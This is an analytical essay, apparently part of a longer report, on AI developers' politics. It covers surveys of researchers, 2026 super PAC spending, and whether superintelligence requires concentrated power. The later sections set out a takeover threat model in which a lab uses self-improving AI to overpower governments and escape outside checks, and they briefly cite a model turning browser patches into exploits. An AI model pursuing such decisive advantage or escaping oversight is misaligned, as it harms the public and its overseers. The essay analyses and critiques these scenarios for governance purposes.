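There seems to be no large study of the builders' visions, and the closest one covers a different kind of text. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, Onur Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI law and found that different groups described the problems with AI in distinct and often conflicting ways. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examines 35 statements on AI by African governments and the African Union. It abandoned automatic sorting by topic because the collection was too small and too varied, and a set of fourteen essays would be even less suitable for that method.

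Two further studies could link the texts to companies' actions and readers' opinions. Researchers could compare each company's scores with its lobbying records to see whether companies that write about non-technical solutions also support binding rules. They could also run an experiment in which half the readers are told that humanity discovered an algorithm and half that researchers at a few companies did, then ask everyone who should control AI. If the answers didn't differ, critics would have to drop the claim that this wording protects the owners.

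## Evidence from people: surveys and political donations

Surveys and donation records are slightly better evidence of people's beliefs than a close reading of an essay, which can't show whether its author believes it or whether the author's colleagues agree. If superintelligence projects attract eugenicists, opponents of organised labour or supporters of the far right, the survey answers and political donations of people in the field should show some sign of it.

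### What AI researchers worry about

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team, at University College London, collected the names of people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, emailed 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% of respondents named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

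The 3% depends heavily on how the question was worded. Someone who sees a one in ten chance of human extinction may still worry most about fraud that is happening now. Another 4% named the closely related problem of keeping AI under control. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she did most of the sorting by hand and that subjective judgement shaped the categories. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked a different question and found that 77% of 111 experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought people generally overstate them.

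The London team didn't report how respondents vote, but some of their questions were political in a broader sense. Most respondents thought the technology industry had too much say over research priorities. They were keen on government money for AI in healthcare and education and much less keen on military AI. Only a quarter would let companies train models on anything publicly available. Among academics, 47% wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission first, compared with 43% of industry researchers. This small gap is evidence against the idea that companies attract researchers with very different views on ownership.

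About half of respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and they were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. That fits O'Sullivan's argument about inevitability, but people already enthusiastic about AI may simply find AGI easier to believe in.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%, including people who started it but didn't finish. The 4,260 replies they used came from 4.3% of the people they invited. They acknowledge that the people who answered probably differ from those who didn't, and a large sample doesn't fix this. For example, if a survey went to 50,000 researchers on the left and 50,000 on the right, and 10% of those on the left replied but only 5% of those on the right, two-thirds of the 7,500 replies would come from the left. Inviting ten times as many people would not change that share if the response rates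 stayed the same.

The survey reveals even less about company leaders. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest included civil servants as well as company staff. If the heads of twenty AI companies had all replied, they would have made up less than 0.5% of the sample, too few to move any result by a full percentage point. The survey is also weak evidence against Gebru and Torres, who already say that many people in the race to AGI don't hold the ideologies behind it.

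### Surveys that ask about politics

Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) did measure political ideology, in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, to see whether it was associated with their views of AI's risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% of these scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public, and 21% were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. Bao and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published academic articles, and about 8% replied, so their sample has the same weaknesses as the London one. Their question also differs slightly from the critics', because even if conservative scientists were more optimistic about AI, we still wouldn't know how many conservatives work at OpenAI.

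Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, are closer to the movements that critics write about. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 of them for the company AE Studio (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. On a standard test of moral values, they scored low on tradition and high on compassion. Their scores on liberty varied widely, so some may be libertarians, but libertarianism doesn't seem to be the group's shared view.

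Almost all of these people answered a post on LessWrong, the rationalists' website. That makes them a poor sample of AI researchers but a fairly useful one for testing claims about rationalists. Most were under 30, although 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

One result bears on the charge that these communities rank people by intelligence. Respondents rated how much they valued high intelligence, then guessed how much the community did. Their guesses were too high by a factor of about 2.5. So even insiders see the community this way, but they seem to exaggerate how much its members value intelligence. However, respondents may have played down a belief they know looks bad.

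Effective altruists lean further left. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,500 of them in 2019, and 72% placed themselves on the left or centre-left and about 3% on the right or centre-right. The group's later surveys also found a large left-leaning majority. This is good evidence against calling ordinary members right-wing. It is much weaker evidence against the charge about eugenics, because we can't infer people's views on race, disability or choosing embryos from whether they are on the left or right. Many American eugenicists of the early twentieth century considered themselves progressives.

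The best survey of people who run technology companies dates back to 2017, when David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra questioned more than 600 founders and chief executives. They published the results in 2019 in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. The respondents were liberal on social questions, trade and immigration, and they supported higher taxes on the rich to pay for programmes such as universal healthcare. But they were conservative about regulation and wanted unions to have less influence. They also tended to think it fair for a florist to raise prices on a holiday. Someone with that view would find Zuckerberg's auction of computing power quite natural.

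This combination of support for redistribution and opposition to regulation fits the builders' essays better than "left" or "right" does. Altman's dividend would have moved trillions of dollars from owners to everyone else without giving workers any more power over their employers. The combination may also help explain why some of these people changed sides. A founder with these views can vote Democratic until Democrats propose to regulate his industry. Andreessen gave Biden's hostility to AI as one reason for leaving the Democrats. But few of the people in the 2017 survey were building AGI, and nobody has published a comparable survey of the people who are.

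### The money in the 2026 midterms

Campaign records list the leaders by name. Most of the money in 2026 went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Two networks dominated, and their figures below come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that analysed federal filings, and from *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026).

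| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to a linked non-profit; Amodei, $1 million; five Anthropic employees, $2.2 million together |
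| Party | One arm for each | One arm for each |
| On Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in favour |

Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful models. When he ran for Congress, he became the main target of one network and the main beneficiary of the other. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race.

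Published totals for the whole campaign vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before November. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the two biggest groups had raised more than $200 million, according to the groups' own totals. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) gives a total of $250 million, which also includes the cryptocurrency industry.

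The totals that groups announce can be much larger than those in their filings. By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By the end of June, its main committee had reported receipts of $75.8 million. Affiliates may hold some of the difference, and Fearn (2026) notes that the Brockmans had paid only half of the $50 million they had promised. Adding up every committee's receipts would overstate the total, because the main committee passed $10 million to each of its two party arms, and that $20 million would be counted twice.

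It can even be unclear who made a donation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI among the developers and individuals who together gave over $180 million. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has given nothing to any super PAC or candidate and that its staff donate for themselves. Both accounts could be describing the same $25 million from the Brockmans. The money was legally theirs, but a congressman who received help from it would probably connect it with OpenAI, where Greg Brockman works.

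### One large gift or many small ones

Some OpenAI employees gave to the side opposing Brockman. According to Mission Local, 16 employees gave Bores $86,000 directly, and three others gave $405,000 to groups that backed him. At Anthropic, by contrast, employees supported the same causes as Amodei, and 45 of them gave Bores $254,000. Whether OpenAI appears to favor stricter rules on AI therefore depends on whether we count dollars or people.

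Suppose one executive at a company gives $25 million to the right and 400 employees each give $2,000 to the left. The employees give $800,000 in total, so 97% of the money goes to the right, while more than 99% of the donors give to the left. A critic and a defender of the company could each cite one of these figures to support opposite claims about its politics, and both figures would be true. OpenAI's real figures, in a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer, are almost as lopsided.

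| | One large gift | Small gifts | Large gift's share of the money | Small gifts' share of all gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company | $25 million to the right | 400 to the left, $800,000 in total | 97% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI employees | $12.5 million to Leading the Future | 38 to individual candidates, $103,550 in total | 99% | 97% |

Dollar totals are more useful for predicting how the money will affect an election, but the number of donors is a better guide to what people at OpenAI think. Even so, the donors are a small and unusual group. Most of OpenAI's thousands of employees gave nothing to either side. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that these donors have strong opinions, money to give and presumably secure jobs. Employees who didn't donate may agree with them or may not care.

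The law also makes the gap look bigger. In 2026 one person could give a candidate at most $7,000 for the primary and general election together, but could give a super PAC any amount. An employee who gave Bores the maximum may have cared about the race as much as Brockman did.

Smaller choices about how to count donations also affect the results. Transformer's tracker counts gifts rather than people, so a researcher who gave to both Bores and Scott Wiener, another Democrat who wants to regulate AI, appears more than once. It leaves out Anna Brockman's $12.5 million because she doesn't work at OpenAI. Mission Local reports that Google DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000, but $250,000 of that came from one engineer.

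### What a donation says about the donor

The row for OpenAI in the table is more about AI regulation than about left and right. Bores and the man who beat him are both Democrats, and Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big, an arm of Leading the Future, paid for one that told voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. In Texas, another arm, American Mission, paid for one that praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Airing the pro-Gober ad cost about $372,000, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Giving to this network therefore shows a donor's view on regulating AI but reveals very little about his view of Trump.

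The network also seems to have chosen races more to win politicians' goodwill than to change who governs. A donor who wanted a Republican or Democratic Congress would spend where the result was in doubt, but Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Spending on a candidate who is certain to win still earns some gratitude. The campaign-finance experts Sledge interviewed offer another explanation, that the networks avoided attention because they realised how unpopular AI had become. The networks did badly in the competitive races they did enter. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

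Even the network's position on regulation shifted. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* points out that the group endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions to defeat the bill's co-author. A libertarian with firm principles would hardly do that, but a lobby might if it had decided that this law was the least bad one available.

Brockman's other large gift was openly partisan. He and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Mission Local. That gift is similar in size to the invented one, and it is the best evidence in these records of a tie between a leading laboratory and the Trump movement. But it doesn't show why they gave. Trump controls federal policy on AI, and companies with very different cultures have paid to be on good terms with him. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports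 that Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to his 2025 inauguration, and that Google was then asking for permission to train AI on copyrighted material. Altman has courted both parties, and he gave $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who wants to regulate AI.

Gifts that go against the donor's financial interest are better evidence of belief. OpenAI researchers who own shares in the company might lose money under the rules Bores wanted, so their gifts to him were probably sincere. Gifts from Anthropic's staff are harder to interpret, because strict rules could hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic itself.

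Public filings also omit donations made through groups that don't name their donors. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange and once one of effective altruism's largest funders, had a reputation as a Democratic donor. After his company collapsed in 2022, he said he had given about as much to Republicans out of public view, so the filings would have been a misleading guide to his politics.

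These sources provide almost no evidence on two of the critics' main subjects. A donation to Leading the Future or to Bores doesn't show whether the donor thinks workers should have a say in how their employer uses AI. The 2017 survey included questions about unions, but it didn't cover today's laboratories. Views on race, disability and migrants are even harder to measure, because people with ugly opinions often hide them from researchers. Researchers could at least survey staff at the leading laboratories anonymously, using questions from national surveys, and compare their answers with those of other software engineers.

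### Whether the staff can change anything

Even if a good survey showed that most people at the leading laboratories were on the left, that would matter only if their views affected what the companies do.

There is some evidence that employees can influence an executive's political donations. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in the autumn that he had no plans to pay the second $25 million he had promised to Leading the Future, and called the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and credits pressure from employees. But Bores had lost by then, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, so Brockman may no longer have thought the donation was worthwhile.

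Staff have also used their power to keep a leader, as they did for Altman in 2023. Others have left after failing to change a company's direction. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned publicly in July 2026 over the company's contract with the Pentagon.

Li thinks these employees have influence because their talent is hard to replace. That influence may not last. If OpenAI succeeds in automating AI research, the employees whose politics differ most visibly from those of the company's president will be among the first whose threats to leave no longer carry weight.

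## Whether building superintelligence requires concentrated power

If Greg Brockman left OpenAI, the next president might give money to different politicians, but the company would still need enormous amounts of computing power. Some critics think this need matters more than anyone's opinions. If building superintelligence requires putting chips, electricity and money under the control of very few people, every builder will end up with concentrated power, even one who opposes it.

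### Bombs, railways and tomatoes

Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), asks when a technology has politics of its own. Sometimes people choose a machine for a political purpose. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then he had used them to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. In his more famous example, Winner says Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers. That example is shakier, because buses weren't allowed on the parkways anyway, as the sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out.

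McCormick could have bought different machines or none. Winner also considers the stronger claim that some technologies can't work without a particular political order. His clearest case is the atomic bomb, which is so destructive that any country that owns one has to keep it under a strict chain of command, even if its army is otherwise democratic. He also discusses Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships need someone in authority, whoever owns them.

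Other technologies are merely compatible with a kind of politics, or suit it better than the alternatives. Supporters of solar power in the 1970s said it suited local democracy because a village could run its own panels. But solar power doesn't require democracy, since a dictatorship can also build large solar farms.

Winner adds that how a technical system is run internally is a separate question from how the society around it is governed. A navy whose sailors obey their captain without a vote may still answer to an elected parliament. Likewise, a laboratory with a strict hierarchy could in principle work for a democracy.

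Winner's closest case to AI is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed. Each machine cost more than $50,000 and saved growers five to seven dollars a ton. The number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Nobody had planned this, but Winner concludes that the machines were "compatible only with a highly concentrated form of tomato growing".

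An expensive machine requires someone to pool the money, but it doesn't require one large owner. French farmers own combine harvesters jointly through thousands of machinery cooperatives, and California's small growers could have tried the same.

### The price of being first

The sums for AI are much larger. SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment for AI in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026) that Musk's Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center in operation, with 946 megawatts for its computers. That is about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes use.

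Anthropic mostly rents its computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion and thinks it will need more. Some of the computers it rents belong to Musk's SpaceX. According to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in cachecow's forum thread *SpaceX S-1*, Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use the Colossus sites, or about $45 billion in total. Paying a direct competitor that much suggests that Anthropic had few alternatives.

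Most governments couldn't easily join in either. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Part of this gap comes from US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, but those restrictions work only because few companies can make such chips or the machines that produce them.

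SpaceX makes a blunter case than most critics that building superintelligence requires concentrated power. It tells investors that the main limits on AI are now chips, data centres and electricity, and that the future of AI will be "determined by the control of the physical stack". It also describes a loop in which cheaper computing leads to better models, which attract more users. If the loop works as described, whoever gets ahead will tend to stay ahead, and the industry will concentrate even if nobody wants it to. However, SpaceX is selling shares, so it has an incentive to say that its lead will last.

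### What the companies tell investors

Someone has to provide this money before the machines earn it. SpaceX's accounts for 2025 show how much depends on investors' hopes.

| Part of SpaceX | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| Satellite internet | $11.4 billion | +$4.4 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion |
| Total | $18.7 billion | −$2.6 billion |

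Without AI, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. In early 2026, its AI investment was more than nine times its AI revenue. Musk reportedly hoped to raise about $75 billion from the share sale, nearly three times the previous record (Fortune, 2026). Nobody would pay that much for the AI business's present earnings, so investors had to believe in a very different future.

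SpaceX says that combining space, internet connections and AI will lead to "an age of abundance". It estimates the total market open to it at $28.5 trillion a year, a little less than the annual output of the United States, though the same document warns investors not to give its market estimates "undue weight". AI makes up 93% of that total, mostly in products for businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). The company also wants to put AI computers into orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. Adding 100 gigawatts of them a year would mean launching about a million tonnes annually, 135 times everything SpaceX had launched up to March 2026.

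Belsunces Gonçalves explains promises on this scale by arguing that a technology with vague uses can attract many kinds of investor and survive disappointments, whereas people soon notice if a drug with one use, like insulin, fails. The SpaceX prospectus fits this explanation well. Anthropic's finances fit it less well, because its customers are paying for something that already works. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $3.9 billion more than it spent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss when the shares became more valuable.

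The prospectuses also offer some evidence against the claim that AI companies warn of catastrophe to attract investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning appears among the risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists reasons not to buy. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions the danger only briefly and plays it down to sound like a normal company. If talk of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic would probably have emphasized it.

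Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as centered on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion in hand, about a sixth of what it has promised to spend on computing. The rest has to come from customers or new investors, so it would be expensive for Anthropic to slow down while its rivals did not. That may be one reason Anthropic, as Mowshowitz reports, will slow its research only if the whole industry does.

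Companies can depend on investors' money without giving them much control. Fortune (2026) notes that listing on a stock exchange gives a company access to the widest possible range of investors. At SpaceX and Anthropic, however, the new shareholders get very little say. Musk has shares with ten votes each and can elect a majority of SpaceX's board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profit. Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic generally choose most of its directors, although Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule them.

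Founders' control of AI companies is a choice, even if the need for so much money isn't, because nothing about neural networks requires the legal arrangements that give founders that control. A stock exchange could insist on one vote per share, and the same data centres would keep running.

### A few months behind

The best argument that building superintelligence doesn't require concentrated power is that people outside the leading companies soon get models with nearly the same abilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best models available to the public. The best downloadable American model was about six months behind. On Epoch AI's broad index of ability, the average delay since January 2026 has been four months, compared with three in its earlier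 estimate.

The delay depends on the test. In October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. That difference matters because developers can train a model, even by accident, on questions already on the internet. A single release can also change the gap. The same analysis found the gap smallest around January 2025, whereas *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it near its widest, almost ten months, in December 2024.

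These estimates leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the real delay is longer. Most downloadable models come from large or well-funded companies such as Alibaba and Amazon. Their releases show that ordinary organisations can run a strong model, but not that those organisations could have trained it.

Falling costs affect training too. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved about every eight months, while the cost of training the most expensive models grew 2.4-fold a year. If the best model today costs $1 billion to train and both trends continue, the best model a year from now will cost $2.4 billion, while matching today's model will take about 35% of the computing it takes now.

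| Years from now | Cost of matching today's best model | Cost of the newest best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $125 million | $5.8 billion |
| 4 | $16 million | $33 billion |

Critics who point to the right-hand column and optimists who point to the middle one can both be correct. A writer at Interconnects says the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". But superintelligence, as defined here, is a fixed level of ability, because the human minds it has to surpass aren't getting much better. If its price also fell like this, the huge sums would be needed only to build it first, and a university might be able to afford it a few years after the first company.

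But spreading an ability widely isn't always good for democracy. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the downloadable Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. If future models could help anyone make a biological weapon just as cheaply, even people who dislike big companies might want those models kept at a few guarded sites under a strict chain of command.

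Winner argued that the atom bomb is so lethal that a centralized chain of command has to control it. Applied to superintelligence, this is a better case for requiring concentrated power than the argument from cost, because it would become stronger as AI became cheaper and more people could build it. Its strength depends on how well people can defend themselves against misuse. Users can install a repaired browser within days, for example, but vaccinating a continent takes much longer. Even if the argument holds, it leaves open whether an elected government, an international body or a chief executive should be at the top of the chain of command.

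### Training, running and earning

Different people could control the training of an AI model, its use, and the income from it, but people who say that AI concentrates power often treat the three as one. Even if a single organization trains a model, many people could run it, and laws could direct the profits to a public body.

| | What seems to be necessary | What varies or could vary |
|---|---|---|
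| Training the model | A great deal of computing and a small group that makes technical decisions | Who appoints the group and who can stop it |
| Running it | Enough chips for the work | Anyone can do it if the developers publish the weights |
| Owning the income | Nothing technical | Investors, workers, taxpayers or everyone |

Anthropic's lease already divides some of this power, since Musk's company owns the buildings and Anthropic decides what runs on the computers it rents. A public body could sign the same kind of lease.

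William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have proposed modelling such a body on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that began in 1964 and built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, which was also too expensive for most countries to build alone. Members invested and voted roughly in proportion to their use of the network. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but a treaty later capped any member at 40%. This is encouraging because the strongest member gave up control of a working system. But Intelsat had no serious commercial rival in its early years, while an AI consortium would have to catch up with several.

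The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a European "CERN for AI" that it estimates would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That is less than half of what SpaceX would invest in AI over three years at its early 2026 rate. Such a laboratory could do useful safety research, but it probably couldn't lead AI development. Under a 2023 plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium, member states would prevent competition by banning everyone else from developing the most advanced AI. This would put the technology under public control and concentrate it more than any company has.

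The cost alone doesn't rule out public ownership. Norway's oil fund, which belongs to about 5.6 million people, is worth roughly $2 trillion, so it could pay for all of Anthropic's computing commitments and have more than half left. Governments could also raise taxes. The American government spends more on defence every year than the total of Anthropic's computing commitments.

There is less evidence that a public owner would do the job well. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a public supercomputer, and published its weights, data and methods. Apertus shows that public institutions can train a working language model in the open, but it was well behind the leading models, so it doesn't show that they could train the best one. Its developers had a tiny fraction of the computers available to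 the leading developers, and a private company with so few would have lagged too.

Cooperative ownership is the hardest to picture at this scale, mainly because of the money. A million members who each put in $1,000 would raise $1 billion, enough for the first row of the cost table but too little for the new best model two years later. They could easily afford to run a downloaded model, but they would need a state's help, such as a tax or a public fund, to get a share of the income from the largest models.

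### Would a lead give anyone too much power?

Suppose a public consortium did build the first superintelligence. Some people think that even this would be dangerous, because the lead itself would put its holder beyond anyone's control. Bostrom calls a lead big enough for world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. One project is the first to build AI that does AI research better than people.
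2. It uses this AI to improve its own systems, so a lead of a few months turns into a huge lead in ability.
3. With far more capable machines, it can overpower any government or company before they catch up.
4. Nobody outside the project can then check what its leaders do.

The first step is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are trying to automate their research. The second depends on how fast progress gets. If ability doubles every six months, a project with a three-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the project eight times as capable. "Twice as capable" has no agreed meaning for a mind, but if progress speeds up, a delay of three or four months in open models may not stay harmless. Rivals could still catch up by using the same method a few weeks later, hiring away the leader's staff or stealing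 its model weights. So far, no company seems to be far ahead. When unreleased models found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography this winter, OpenAI and Anthropic each had one that could do this.

The third step is the weakest. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, which is about as large a lead as any state has had. Yet it couldn't keep the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe, and in 1948, when it had around 50 bombs, it couldn't stop the blockade of Berlin by threatening to use them. Today a country that wanted to dominate a nuclear power would have to disable all its missile submarines at almost the same time and be sure it had succeeded. Better plans would help, but someone would still have to build the sensors and ships, and Amodei lists the physical world among the things that intelligence can't hurry.

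Defenders of the argument reasonably reply that America could have attacked before the Soviets had a bomb and chose not to, so the example shows restraint rather than a lack of power. They can also reasonably say that a bomb only destroys, whereas a superintelligence could design weapons, run factories and persuade people. Taking over one's own country might also be much easier than defeating another nuclear power, especially for a government that no longer needed its workers or soldiers. So the third step looks doubtful between great powers but more plausible within a single state.

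If the whole argument is right, it applies to whoever controls superintelligence. A workers' cooperative with an unbeatable machine could treat outsiders as badly as any billionaire could, and a world government could persecute a minority that had nowhere to flee. The danger would have little to do with capitalism or the far right, and replacing the owners wouldn't remove it. People would have to keep any one group's lead small or make sure that no one person could use it. For example, a consortium could concentrate the ability to build superintelligence but divide the authority over it, by keeping the chips in several countries and requiring most members to approve each large training run.

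### How to tell a requirement from a habit

Railways suggest a way to test whether building superintelligence requires concentrated power. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had very different economies, but train drivers in all three had to follow timetables and signallers' orders. Central control of train movements is therefore a good candidate for something railways require. Ownership ranged from state ministries to private shareholders, so railways did not require private ownership.

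Companies have built all the leading AI models, in China as well as in the United States, and no government has yet paid for a public project of the same size. Because only companies have seriously tried, their success can't show that other kinds of organisation would fail.

The most informative evidence would come from a public or international project with as many chips and as much money as the leading companies. Critics who believe that building superintelligence requires concentrated power should expect such a project either to fall behind or to end up under a few directors whom its members can't remove. If several projects did either under different governments, it would be hard to blame present markets. If one built a leading model, and at some point stopped a training run because its members voted to, that would refute the critics' claim, at least up to that model's level of ability.

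Engineers could also weaken the case that superintelligence requires concentrated power by training models across many sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a small language model on computers spread across three continents. If developers could train a leading model this way, they would no longer need a single giant site, although the chips would still cost as much.

Researchers should test the decisive-lead argument separately, preferably before anyone has such a lead. They could track the gap between the leading laboratories after AI takes over most of their research. If money explains the gap, laboratories with similar numbers of chips should stay close together. If one laboratory pulled further ahead every month while its rivals had just as much computing power, the technology would be causing the concentration.
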